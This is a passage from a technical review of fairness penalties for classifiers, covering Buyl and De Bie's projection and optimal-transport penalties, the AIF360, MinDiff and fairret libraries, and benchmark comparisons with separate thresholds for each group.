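Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie's fairness penalty measures how far a model is from the nearest fair model, whereas most earlier penalties measure a gap between groups. They first did this for models of networks in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (2021), using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the distance. In 2022 they replaced the divergence with a transport cost that depends on how similar people are.

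### Distance to the nearest fair model

The 2021 paper is about link prediction, such as guessing which members of a social network will become friends. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so a site that recommends similar people as friends can deepen segregation. A link-prediction model gives every pair of people a probability of having a link. Demographic parity requires the same average probability for every combination of groups, such as two men, two women, or a man and a woman. Equal opportunity requires this only among pairs that really have a link.

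Many possible models meet either requirement. Buyl and De Bie find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the current model, and train with

log loss + γ × (KL divergence between the nearest fair model and the current one)

where γ is the penalty weight. Apart from a constant, log loss is also a KL divergence, between the data and the model, so the two terms are in the same units. Le Gouic's group had projected predictors onto fair ones too, but they used the projection itself as the finished predictor. Here it only supplies a distance, which the solver recalculates at each step of training:

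1. Take the current model's average probability over all pairs as the target.
2. For each combination of groups, multiply the odds of every link by a common factor, so that the combination's average reaches the target.
3. Measure the divergence between the adjusted model and the current one, add it to the loss, and improve the current model.

Suppose a model of political blogs gives two blogs a 50% chance of being linked if they support the same party and a 10% chance if they support different parties. There are equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, and the target is 30% for each. Reaching the target requires multiplying the odds by 0.43 for same-party pairs and by 3.9 for the others, and the divergence is about 0.12 nats per pair. In this simple case, Kamishima's mutual information is the same divergence measured in the opposite direction, which is 0.10 nats.

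Buyl and De Bie added the penalty to four kinds of network model. The table gives their results for demographic parity on 1,222 political blogs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a real link above a missing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap is the largest difference in average probability between combinations of groups, in percentage points.

| Model | AUC | Gap | AUC with penalty | Gap with penalty |
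|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.927 | 0.4 | 0.925 | 0.4 |
| Dot product | 0.895 | 6.8 | 0.745 | 0.3 |
| Conditional network embedding | 0.962 | 7.7 | 0.882 | 1.0 |
| Graph auto-encoder | 0.891 | 11.8 | 0.775 | 0.2 |

The penalty nearly closed the larger gaps but greatly reduced AUC, because blogs mostly link to others on their own side. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced AUC much less. For the conditional network embedding, the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.6 points to 4.3, while AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.959.

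Buyl and De Bie also compared the penalty with DeBayes, their own earlier modification of the conditional network embedding, and reported that DeBayes did not improve fairness. Their detailed figures contradict this for the blogs, where DeBayes had a gap of 1.2 points with an AUC of 0.937, a much better result for demographic parity than the penalty's. DeBayes gave no improvement on the other two networks, of film ratings and Facebook friendships. The penalty also widened the gap on the film ratings, from 2.4 to 3.4 points for the dot-product model and from 2.9 to 4.1 for the auto-encoder. It increased the time needed to train the dot-product model on the blogs from 60 seconds to 349.

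### Moving scores between people

A projection based on KL divergence multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone in a group, whatever their individual features, as two-naive-Bayes does. In *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie object to fairness methods that rescale scores in this way, and choose a distance that uses people's features.

Buyl and De Bie treat a score as a quantity that each person holds and that can move to somebody else. Moving an amount of score from one person to another costs that amount times the distance between the two people's features. A model's unfairness is the lowest total cost of moving its scores until they are fair. The transport methods in the previous section instead move each person up or down the scale of scores. The closest precedent is from 2021, when Nian Si and colleagues calculated a similar projection but used it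 only to test models for unfairness.

The method works for any linear fairness notion, meaning one that people's scores f satisfy when

sum over people of g × f = 0

where g is a fixed number for each person. For demographic parity, g is (1/the group's share of the population) − 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else. Averaged over everybody, g × f is then the group's average score minus the overall average. Each group adds one such condition, and users can combine conditions for several attributes. For a continuous attribute such as age, the condition is zero covariance with the score.

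Equalised odds needs a condition for each combination of group and true label. The published formula works only if one averages over people with the same label. If one averaged over everybody, as the notation implies, the only solution would be to give everyone a score of 0.

Let h(i) be person i's score under the current model, C(i, j) the distance between persons i and j, and P(i, j) the amount of score that moves from i to j, with P(i, i) the amount that i keeps. The cost is the smallest possible value of

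sum over i and j of C(i, j) × P(i, j)

subject to three conditions:

- Each person's outgoing amounts, including what they keep, add up to h(i).
- The scores that people end up with are fair.
- No amount is negative.

This is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle well. The transport only moves score between individuals, so the fair scores have the same total as the original ones.

Suppose each person has a single feature, which gives them a position on a line. Group A's members are at 0 and 1, and group B's are at 1.1 and 3.

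| Person | Position | Score | Nearest fair score, KL | Nearest fair score, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| Second in A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| First in B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Second in B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

The groups' scores add up to 1.4 and 0.6, so demographic parity requires moving 0.4 from A to B. The shortest route is from the person at 1 to the person at 1.1, a distance of 0.1, so the transport cost is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If B's first member were at 2 instead, the same amount would move a distance of 1, and the transport cost would be 0.40. The gap between the groups' average scores is 0.4 in both cases, and the KL divergence is also the same.

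A fair score should lie between 0 and 1, but the programme limits only how much a person can give, not how much they can receive, so a fair score can exceed 1. If group A's scores were 0.8 and 1 and group B's were 0.9 and 0.1, the first member of B would end up with 1.3.

### Making the cost usable in training

The exact solution of a linear programme can jump when the scores change slightly, which makes it a poor guide for gradient descent. Buyl and De Bie therefore use a standard remedy, entropic smoothing. They subtract ε times the entropy of the plan from the cost, where

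entropy = −(sum over i and j of P(i, j) × [ln P(i, j) − 1])

This favours plans that spread score over many people, and ε sets how strongly. The best plan is now unique and has the form

P(i, j) = exp([λ(i) + μ × g(j) − C(i, j)] / ε)

with one number λ for each person and one μ for each fairness condition (if there are several conditions, their μ × g terms add up). A batch of 1,000 people has a million possible movements between them, but with two groups the solver needs only 1,002 numbers to describe the plan. It finds them by maximising the dual function, whose highest value equals the smoothed cost:

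sum over i of λ(i) × h(i) − ε × (sum over i and j of P(i, j))

The solver alternates between two updates:

1. Set λ(i) to ε × ln h(i) − ε × ln(sum over j of exp([μ × g(j) − C(i, j)] / ε)). This makes person i's outgoing amounts add up to their score. The λ values don't depend on one another, so a computer can update them all at once.
2. Search numerically for the μ that makes the resulting scores fair, because no formula gives it directly.

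One round was often enough in practice. Each λ value is also the rate at which the smoothed cost rises with that person's score, which is the derivative that gradient descent uses.

Smoothing creates a new problem, because even a fair model now has a cost other than zero. To correct this, Buyl and De Bie solve a second version of the problem, in which the final scores may be as unfair as the model's original ones but no more so. They subtract its cost from the first. If the model is already fair, the two problems are identical and the difference is exactly zero. The finished objective is

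(1 − α) × log loss + α × (smoothed cost − correction)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty weight.

The proof shows that a fair model has a penalty of zero, but Buyl and De Bie acknowledge that an unfair model can too, if the best plan for the second problem happens to end in fair scores. Strong smoothing makes this likely. As ε grows, the best plan spreads each person's score evenly over the whole batch, so everybody ends up with the same score, whatever the model. On Adult, the penalty had no effect at ε = 10. At 0.1 and 1, it drove scores towards 0 or 1 without making them look fair. At 0.001 and 0.01, it worked as intended, and men's and women's scores became more alike as α rose. The main experiments used 0.001.

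### Results on four datasets

Buyl and De Bie trained logistic regressions without the sensitive attributes as inputs. They compared the transport penalty with no penalty, Jiang's barycentre penalty, and a norm penalty, which adds up the absolute gaps in average scores. For each setting, they averaged the results over ten random splits of the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The last two columns compare the transport penalty's trade-off between AUC and fairness with the others.

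| Dataset | Records | Task | Sensitive attribute | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | High income | Sex and race together | Similar | Better |
| Bank | 41,188 | Subscribing to a deposit | Age, continuous or split at 38 | Similar | Similar on test data |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Sex | Similar | No clear difference |
| Diabetes | 45,715 | Readmission to hospital within 30 days | Sex | Similar | Better |

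The advantage on Adult was clearest when the penalty was strong enough to leave little unfairness, and it held for both sex and race. The result on Diabetes matters less because none of the models predicted readmission well, with AUC of only about 0.60 to 0.62 on the training data. Buyl and De Bie suggest, but did not test, that the method suits equalised odds because people with the same label tend to have similar features, which makes it easy to exchange score between them.

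For equalised odds, the comparison included only the norm penalty, because the available code for the barycentre penalty handles only demographic parity. The 2021 penalty was left out, though it would have been the most informative comparison. Like the optimal transport method, it projects onto fair models, but it ignores features, so including it could have separated the benefit of projection from that of transport. Much of the benefit may come from projection, since Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, found that a KL projection outperformed a penalty on gaps for demographic parity and equal opportunity.

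The tests also measured fairness by the correlation between scores and the sensitive attribute, which is zero whenever two groups have equal average scores. This measure suits the transport penalty for demographic parity, which, like the prejudice remover, is zero whenever the averages are equal. Jiang's penalty compares whole distributions. The correlation does not reflect this broader comparison, so the penalty's similar result on demographic parity is more impressive. Buyl and De Bie accept that their requirement is only a relaxation when decisions are made by applying a threshold to the scores, and they assume that decisions are random draws from the scores.

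The transport penalty clearly offers flexibility. It could reduce unfairness by sex and by race in one training run and could use age without dividing it into bands, though the norm penalty could do both as well. For age, the transport penalty accounts only for covariance, and Buyl and De Bie note that it can miss non-linear dependence.

### Does the cost reward the right thing?

Buyl and De Bie argue that a penalty should give more weight to people with similar features and very different scores, but their cost does nearly the opposite. In the worked example, the clearest sign of discrimination is the pair at 1 and 1.1, who are almost identical but score 0.6 and 0.3. The cost is only 0.04 because these two are so close. If one of them were moved to 2, the cost would be ten times as high.

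The nearest fair scores don't bring the similar pair closer together either. The person at 1 gets 0.2 and the person at 1.1 gets 0.7, so the first goes from scoring 0.3 higher than the second to scoring 0.5 lower. The KL projection gives them 0.38 and 0.50, which treats the two more similarly.

There are reasonable arguments for using a cost of this kind to find the smallest repair to a model, but they don't make it a good measure of how badly the model treats similar people. Among the ways of making scores fair, exchanging score between similar people probably disturbs the model's useful distinctions the least. The cost also indicates how much a model would have to change, and a gap between groups with nothing in common may need a bigger change.

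The λ values give the penalty's effect on each score during training. Ignoring smoothing, raising either of A's scores in the example by 0.01 adds 0.0005 to the cost, and raising either of B's lowers it by the same amount. The penalty therefore pushes all the scores in a group equally hard, as a penalty on the gap in averages does. The distance between the groups affects only how strong the push is, and it is ten times stronger when B's first member is at 2.

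The push varies within a group only when the people nearest the other group have too little score to cover the required transfer. Suppose A's scores were 1 at position 0 and 0.2 at position 1. Parity would then require moving 0.3, with 0.2 coming from position 1 and the rest from position 0, at a transport cost of 0.13. Raising the score at position 1 from 0.2 to 0.3 would lower the cost to 0.085, because more of the score could come from the position closer to B. So the penalty would push that person's score up, although group A already has the higher average score. This may help B indirectly, since a model that raises the score at 1 will probably raise it at 1.1 too. But with two groups and demographic parity, the push is always the same for everyone in the lower-scoring group, however closely some of them resemble people in the other group.

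All of this depends on the distance the user chooses, as in Dwork's individual fairness. Buyl and De Bie used the ordinary straight-line distance between people's non-sensitive features. This distance gives a feature more weight if its units are smaller, so measuring working time in minutes instead of hours would make it count 60 times as much. The distance also includes features that stand in for the sensitive attribute. If a dataset codes "husband" and "wife" as separate yes-or-no columns, a married man and a married woman who match in everything else are still about 1.4 apart.

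### The price of comparing everyone

The method compares every person in a batch with every other, so doubling the batch size quadruples the work. A batch of 1,000 requires a million distances, while the norm penalty needs only the 1,000 scores. Using all of Adult's training data at once would require about 1.3 billion distances. Training in batches avoids this but makes the groups look further apart than they are, because a person's closest counterpart is often in a different batch. In the notes to their code, Buyl and De Bie suggest saving time by running fewer rounds of updates and accepting less exact solutions.

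Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, criticise transport methods of this kind because they often have to either solve a large linear programme or estimate gradients from part of the data. Buyl and De Bie's method avoids the linear programme by smoothing, but still estimates gradients from part of the data.

### What later researchers did with the idea

In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) also use distances between people's features, but resemblance does not itself lower the penalty. They first pair the members of two groups so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible, then penalise the average difference between partners' scores. Distance affects only who is paired with whom. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.4 whether B's first member is at 1.1 or 2.

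Even this method doesn't always compare the most similar people. It pairs the person at 1 with the one at 3, because otherwise the people at 0 and 3 would be partners, at a distance of 3. It still improves on requiring equal averages. Kim and colleagues proved that the average difference between partners is at least the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' scores, so a penalty of zero means the score distributions are identical.

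Kim and colleagues compared their matching method with Agarwal's reductions approach, a penalty on the squared gap in average scores, and adversarial training, but not with Buyl and De Bie's method. On the Dutch census, they set all four methods to leave the same gap in average scores between men and women. Among married people, the gap in positive decisions was then 20 points with matching and between 24 and 37 points with the others. Among unmarried people, it was 7 points with matching and 6 with Agarwal's method. Kim and colleagues also changed only the sensitive attribute in each person's record and counted how often the decision stayed the same. On the Adult dataset, it stayed the same for 93.5% of people with matching and 91.5% with Agarwal's method, at almost equal accuracy. Matching did best on this test on three of the four datasets.

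Other researchers have mostly continued to compare scores. In its survey of earlier work, *FairPOT* (2025), a method for adjusting finished scores, describes Buyl and De Bie's penalty as a Wasserstein distance between groups' score distributions, which is the approach Buyl and De Bie were trying to improve on. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) applies a Wasserstein-2 penalty to gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and remain popular for data in tables. The penalty pulls each person's score towards the score at the same rank in the other group, whatever the two people's features. The main difficulty is that trees give many people identical scores, which leaves the ranking, and so the direction of the pull, undefined. *OT-FairBoost* solves this by calculating the pull as if the person's score were very slightly higher than the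 scores tied with it.

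## How did fairness penalties become shared software?

Developers can get ready-made fairness penalties from IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Google's MinDiff or fairret, a library by Buyl, MaryBeth Defrance and De Bie. AIF360 made Kamishima's penalty easy to run but kept most of its limitations. MinDiff works with neural networks and compares two groups' scores. fairret separates the fairness definition from the penalty, so users can combine any of eight built-in definitions with any of five penalties.

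### IBM's copy of the prejudice remover

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gave nine methods from eight papers a common interface. A user calls one function to train a method and another to make predictions. The first release included only two in-processing methods, the prejudice remover and adversarial training.

IBM reused existing code for the prejudice remover in AIF360. Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had adapted Kamishima's original scripts in 2017 for a project that compared fair classifiers, and IBM modified their copy. AIF360 writes the data to a text file, runs the old training script as a separate program, and later reads the predictions from another file. Users therefore get the original solver, which helps anyone who wants to check the published results, but they presumably also get its tendency to stop at poor solutions.

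The wrapper accepts one sensitive attribute at a time and reduces it to two values, privileged or not, so a user who wants to protect several racial groups has to merge them. The model is always a logistic regression, and the wrapper passes it the sensitive attribute for both training and prediction. The default penalty weight of 1 may have little effect, since even a weight of 5 lowered the Calders-Verwer score only from 0.189 to 0.143 in the 2012 tests on Adult.

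According to notes in the code, the original training script also seemed to drop every feature that came after the sensitive attribute in the file. The wrapper avoids this by always writing the attribute as the last feature, just before the label.

IBM deleted the scripts it didn't need, including the one for two-naive-Bayes, so AIF360's users got the prejudice remover without the simpler method that had outperformed it in Kamishima's paper. AIF360's documentation still includes the prejudice remover, along with two versions of Agarwal's reductions approach. A tutorial on medical spending teaches the prejudice remover together with reweighing.

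### Google's penalty for content moderation

Google wanted a penalty for classifiers such as those that decide whether to remove a comment as toxic. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, explain that Google often couldn't set a different threshold for each group because it doesn't know most users' demographics. Google had also tried adversarial training, but models broke down so often during training that product teams became wary.

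MinDiff minimises

log loss on all examples + weight × difference between two groups' scores on harmless examples

The second term needs demographic data for only a small sample of examples, and the finished classifier needs none. Applying the term only to harmless examples pushes the classifier towards removing harmless comments at the same rate for both groups. This is a form of equal opportunity, because the good outcome for someone who wrote a harmless comment is that it stays up.

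The first version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between score and group. With two groups, a correlation of zero requires only equal average scores, though Prost and Beutel describe the penalty as equalising the variance too. They then switched to maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions. On an academic benchmark, the new version closed more of the gap in false positive rates and lost less accuracy. Google used MinDiff in several of its content-moderation classifiers and released it for TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. TensorFlow's *MinDiff overview* advises product owners to decide deliberately how much performance they are willing to give up.

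Microsoft's Fairlearn, released the same year, relies mainly on Agarwal's reductions approach instead of a penalty. Two of that method's inventors, Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach, helped build Fairlearn. It repeatedly retrains a user's ordinary model on reweighted data, without changing the model's loss function. Buyl and colleagues object that Fairlearn and AIF360 require a model that the toolkit can retrain, whereas developers of neural networks usually write their own training loops in libraries such as PyTorch. They designed fairret as an extra loss term for those loops.

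### Which kinds of fairness can fairret handle?

A fairret user first chooses a statistic that should be the same for every group. The statistic has the form

sum over the group of (α₀ + h × β₀) / sum over the group of (α₁ + h × β₁)

where h is a person's score. The four coefficients can depend on the person's features and true label, but not on the group or the model. Mathematicians call such a ratio linear-fractional. The table applies four of the built-in definitions to the bank's twenty loan decisions from the first example, where y is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for the others.

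| Definition | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | h | 1 | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| Equal opportunity | h × y | y | 6/8 | 3/4 |
| Predictive parity | h × y | h | 6/7 | 3/4 |
| Treatment equality | (1 − h) × y | h × (1 − y) | 2/1 | 1/1 |

Predictive parity requires groups to have equal precision, the share of approved applicants who would repay. Treatment equality requires groups to have the same ratio of wrong refusals to wrong approvals.

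In the first two rows, the model affects only the top of the fraction, so setting the statistics equal gives a linear equation in the scores. In the last two rows, the model also affects the bottom, so penalties and constraints that rely on a linear equation don't work. Suppose a bank has two classifiers and tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which one to use. The first has a precision of 90% for both sexes and approves 10 men and 30 women. The second has a precision of 50% for both and approves 30 men and 10 women. Each satisfies predictive parity, but choosing between them by coin toss gives a precision of (9 + 15)/40 = 60% for men and (27 + 5)/40 = 80% for women. If two classifiers satisfy equal opportunity, mixing them this way always satisfies it too.

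Elisa Celis and colleagues dealt with such ratios in 2019 by setting many pairs of upper and lower bounds on the groups' statistics and solving a separate problem for each. Buyl and colleagues instead require every group to match the current model's overall statistic, c. For precision, the requirement becomes

sum over the group of h × (y − c) = 0

which is linear once c is fixed. In the loan example, c is 9/11, and the sum is 0.27 for men and −0.27 for women. The library recalculates c as the model changes during training. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this process converges.

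### Violation and projection penalties

The user then chooses how to turn unequal statistics into a penalty. A violation penalty looks only at the statistics themselves. One version of fairret's norm penalty is

sum over groups of |group's statistic / overall statistic − 1|

Dividing by the overall statistic keeps a model from lowering the penalty just by shrinking all its scores. Another version, SmoothMax, approximates the largest of these violations.

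A projection penalty measures how far the scores are from the nearest fair ones, as Buyl and De Bie's 2021 penalty for networks did. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) version is

lowest possible average of f × ln(f/h) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − h))

where the fair scores f must give every group the statistic c. fairret also has projections based on two other distances, but none of them uses the similarity between people, as the 2022 transport method does.

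Either kind fits into an ordinary training loop:

```
for each batch of features, groups and labels:
    scores  = model(features)
    loss    = average log loss of scores against labels
    penalty = fairness_penalty(scores, groups, labels)
    total   = loss + weight * penalty
    adjust the model's parameters to reduce total
```

Suppose a batch contains two men and two women, and the user wants demographic parity. The men's average score is 0.7, the women's is 0.3 and the overall average is 0.5. The log loss is 0.57. The norm penalty is |0.7/0.5 − 1| + |0.3/0.5 − 1| = 0.8, and the KL penalty is 0.09. At a weight of 1, the total loss is 1.37 with the norm penalty and 0.66 with the KL penalty. In the last three columns of the table, a positive number means the term pushes the score up. A push of 1.40 means that raising the score by 0.01 lowers the term by about 0.014.

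| Person | Score | Nearest fair score (KL) | Log loss | Norm penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who repaid | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.31 | −0.60 | −0.28 |
| Man who did not | 0.6 | 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.60 | −0.23 |
| Woman who repaid | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 0.23 |
| Woman who did not | 0.2 | 0.38 | −0.31 | 1.40 | 0.28 |

The norm penalty pushes equally on every score within a group, but it pushes women's scores up more than twice as hard as it pushes men's down, because raising the overall average also shrinks the relative gap. That should work against the outcome in Kamishima's tests, where the gap narrowed mainly because both sexes got fewer positive predictions. The KL penalty pushes hardest on the scores of the highest-scoring man and the lowest-scoring woman, which can move the furthest.

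The two penalties' weights aren't comparable. At a weight of 1, the norm penalty outweighs the log loss for the man who repaid, so his score falls. With the KL penalty at the same weight, the log loss slightly outweighs the penalty, so his score rises a little.

Buyl and colleagues run a general-purpose solver at every training step to find the nearest fair scores. They found that ten rounds of the solver were enough, since running it longer at each step didn't make the final model any fairer.

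fairret can handle several sensitive attributes in one penalty, but it checks each separately. Suppose a model gives black women and white men a score of 0.7, and black men and white women 0.3. If the four groups are the same size, every race and each sex averages 0.5, so the penalty is zero. Buyl and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same four scores, though they misidentify who gets the low ones. A user could treat each combination as its own group, but each would then have fewer members. For a continuous attribute such as age, the demographic parity penalty detects only straight-line dependence.

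### Where fairret worked and where it failed

Buyl and colleagues avoided Adult and the German credit data because of criticism of their quality and age. They used four other datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Task | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 41,108 | Subscribing to a deposit | Age, marital status |
| Credit card | 30,000 | Defaulting next month | Sex, education, marital status, age |
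| Law school | 65,535 | Admission | Race, sex |
| ACSIncome | 195,665 | Income above $50,000 | Age, marital status, sex, race |

On each dataset they trained a neural network that didn't receive the sensitive attributes as inputs. They trained it for 100 passes through the data and left out the penalty for the first 20, so the network could learn something before the penalty constrained it. They used batches of 4,096 people because small batches exaggerate unfairness. In a separate test, the average SmoothMax penalty was close to its full-data value once batches reached about 1,024 people.

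For demographic parity and equal opportunity, SmoothMax and the KL projection both reduced unfairness with little loss of AUC, and the projection clearly outperformed SmoothMax. Both also beat the prejudice remover, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) and an adversarial method. That comparison favoured fairret, because the older methods could protect only one attribute while the tests measured unfairness across all protected attributes. When Buyl and colleagues repeated the tests with a single attribute, the KL projection still had the best trade-off for demographic parity.

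Predictive parity and treatment equality were much harder to enforce. SmoothMax never increased unfairness, but the KL projection worsened both fairness and AUC in most cases, as did the three older methods. Buyl and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, since SmoothMax reduced unfairness much more consistently on the training data than on new data.

Another likely reason is that equalizing precision can make predictions worse. In the batch above, precision calculated from the scores is 0.8/1.4 = 57% for men and 0.4/0.6 = 67% for women. Moving to the nearest scores with equal precision raises the score of the man who repaid from 0.80 to 0.82 and lowers the score of the man who didn't from 0.60 to 0.55, which improves the men's predictions. But it also lowers the score of the woman who repaid from 0.40 to 0.36 and raises the score of the woman who didn't from 0.20 to 0.24, so the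 penalty trains the model to distinguish less well between women. SmoothMax pushes the scores in the same directions, so this can't explain why it did better than the projection.

In a shorter paper in 2024, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie concluded that the best penalty depends on the dataset and the fairness definition. Buyl and colleagues, who maintain the fairret library, also warn in the introduction to its code that technical tools like it have limited ability to make real decisions fair. The library has a small following. In August 2025 its GitHub repository had 30 stars, which users leave as bookmarks, and its code hadn't changed for a year. By contrast, 72 people have contributed code to AIF360, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

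### How common are penalties?

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, reviewed 341 papers that propose or apply ways to make classifiers fairer. Of these, 212 changed the training, 123 changed the data and 56 changed the finished model or its outputs, with some papers counted more than once. The survey lists 51 papers under regularisation and 74 under constraints.

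The count of 51 is probably too low, because regularisation and constraints are hard to separate. Hort and colleagues list SearchFair, Cho's kernel density method and Scutari's ridge penalty under constraints, though all three add a penalty to the loss. The earliest entry under regularisation is the Eindhoven group's 2010 decision tree.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from a few datasets. Among the 324 papers with experiments, 77% used Adult, 51% used COMPAS and 30% used the German credit data. The average paper used 2.7 datasets. Frances Ding and colleagues showed in 2021 that results on income data like Adult's depend on the threshold separating high earners from low earners, so a method that does well at Adult's $50,000 threshold might not do well at another. They released newer census data, including ACSIncome, but only three of the surveyed papers used these data.

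The papers also used a narrow range of models. Logistic regression appeared in 140 papers and neural networks in 102, and only 24% of the papers that changed the training tried more than one kind of model. Hort and colleagues found 109 different fairness metrics. The most common was the gap in positive decisions, used in 136 papers, while only four reported mutual information, which Kamishima's penalty minimises. Of the 184 papers that changed the training and compared their results with something, 66 included no other fairness method in the comparison.

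### From data mining to machine learning

Early work on fair classifiers came mostly from data mining, and a few research groups developed most of the penalties described so far. The table shows where some of their main papers appeared.

| Group | Contribution | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven University of Technology | Independence constraints, fair decision trees | Data-mining workshop 2009, data-mining conference 2010 |
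| AIST (a Japanese national research institute) and the University of Tsukuba | Prejudice remover | Data-mining workshop 2011, ECML PKDD 2012 |
| Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | Covariance constraint | AISTATS 2017 |
| University of Pennsylvania | Penalties on cross pairs | Preprint 2017 |
| Google | Correlation penalty, later MinDiff | AI ethics conference 2019 |
| DeepMind | Wasserstein penalty | UAI 2019 |
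| Ghent University | Projection penalties, fairret | ECML PKDD 2021, NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2024 |

The European conference ECML PKDD covers both machine learning and data mining, while AISTATS, UAI, NeurIPS and ICLR focus on machine learning and AI. Hort and colleagues found fewer than ten papers a year on fair classifiers until 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. That growth came largely from machine learning, where NeurIPS published 38 of the surveyed papers and ICML published 27. A conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT, began in 2018 and published 13. Data-mining venues continued to publish such papers every year, but AI venues published more than twice as many overall.

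The Eindhoven and AIST groups worked with naive Bayes, decision trees and logistic regression on tables of census records. As the work moved to machine-learning conferences, researchers increasingly wanted penalties for neural networks, so much of the later work deals with small batches and smooth surrogates.

De Bie connects the two ends of this history. In 2012, while at the University of Bristol, De Bie joined Flach and Cristianini in editing *Machine Learning and Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, the ECML PKDD proceedings that contain Kamishima's corrected prejudice remover. Nine years later, De Bie, by then at Ghent, and Buyl published their first projection penalty at the same conference.

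## Do fairness penalties beat simpler methods?

Fairness penalties usually don't beat simpler methods if the decision-maker has an accurate score and can use the sensitive attribute. In that case, setting a separate threshold for each group gives decisions about as accurate and as equal as those of any penalty. Penalties are more useful when the decision-maker doesn't know each person's group, or when people will use the scores directly. The evidence comes from a mathematical argument about thresholds and from benchmarks, which run many methods on the same data. Kamishima's adjusted thresholds beat the prejudice remover on two datasets, but few later benchmarks repeated that comparison, so part of the answer rests on indirect evidence.

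### The first benchmarks

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared the prejudice remover, Zafar's covariance constraint, two-naive-Bayes and Feldman's data repair with ordinary classifiers in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They used Adult, German credit, two versions of the COMPAS records, and the exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotions. They ran each method on ten random splits of each dataset, training on two thirds of the records. For the prejudice remover, they tried penalty weights from 0 to 300.

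No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. A single method's results also varied a lot across train-test splits. When the sensitive attribute was sex, Zafar's constraint had perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness on Adult, but its ratio of women's to men's positive predictions was so unstable that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to recommend the method. Small test sets explain some of the variation. Each test set of firefighters had about 39 people, a third of the data, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Test set size can't be the main reason on Adult, where each test set had about 10,000 people.

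Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran a much larger comparison, with 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets, including images. They tested only methods that change the training: the prejudice remover, the kernel-based HSIC penalty, penalties on gaps in average scores, and two adversarial methods. HSIC had the best overall trade-off, ahead of the prejudice remover, though it did less well on images. With most of the penalties, raising the weight usually made a model fairer. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, with no consistent trade-off.

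Han and colleagues also found that measures of fairness fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tables and images. Results were steadier when they stopped training only after the step size had become very small. But they didn't test separate thresholds for each group, so their benchmark can help a developer choose among penalties but not decide whether to use one.

### Why are separate thresholds hard to beat?

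Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact probability of repaying, given everything in their record, including their group. Approving someone with probability p is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing them is a mistake with probability p. There are eight applicants:

| Group | Probabilities of repaying |
|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| B | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

The lender can find the most accurate decisions that satisfy demographic parity as follows:

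1. Ignore fairness at first and approve everyone above 0.5. This accepts three people from A and one from B, with 2.0 expected mistakes.
2. To satisfy demographic parity, approve the same number from each group. Whatever that number is, choose the people most likely to repay, because swapping one of them for somebody less likely to repay adds mistakes. The best rule within each group is therefore a threshold.
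3. Compare the possible numbers. Approving nobody or everybody gives 4.0 expected mistakes, approving one or three from each group gives 2.8, and approving two gives 2.4.

The lender should approve two people from each group, which it can do with thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A model trained with a penalty can't do better with the same information, because these steps cover every possible set of approvals.

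In 2023 Ruicheng Xian, Lang Yin and Han Zhao showed that this is an optimal transport problem, and extended the result to more than two groups and more than two possible decisions. In the yes-or-no case, each probability moves to 0 for a refusal or to 1 for an approval, and the transport cost is the distance moved. Moving 0.8 to 1 has a transport cost of 0.2, which is also the chance that the approval is a mistake. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to end up at 1. The lowest total transport cost that meets this requirement is therefore the lowest expected number of mistakes, which is 2.4 here.

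The 2020 barycentre results give the fair scores closest to the original ones, whereas this result gives the fair decisions with the fewest mistakes. This result assumes that the classifier knows each person's group and can decide at random for people exactly at a threshold. These random decisions may be needed to make the rates equal.

Separate thresholds are also the best rule for equal opportunity, because approving the people most likely to repay raises the true positive rate with the fewest bad loans. Equalised odds is harder to achieve because the lender must also match false positive rates. If the score predicts repayment better for A than for B, the lender may have to make some of A's decisions at random. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proved in 2016 that adjusting a finished score in this way is close to optimal if the score is close to the best possible in squared error.

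### Does the argument hold for real scores?

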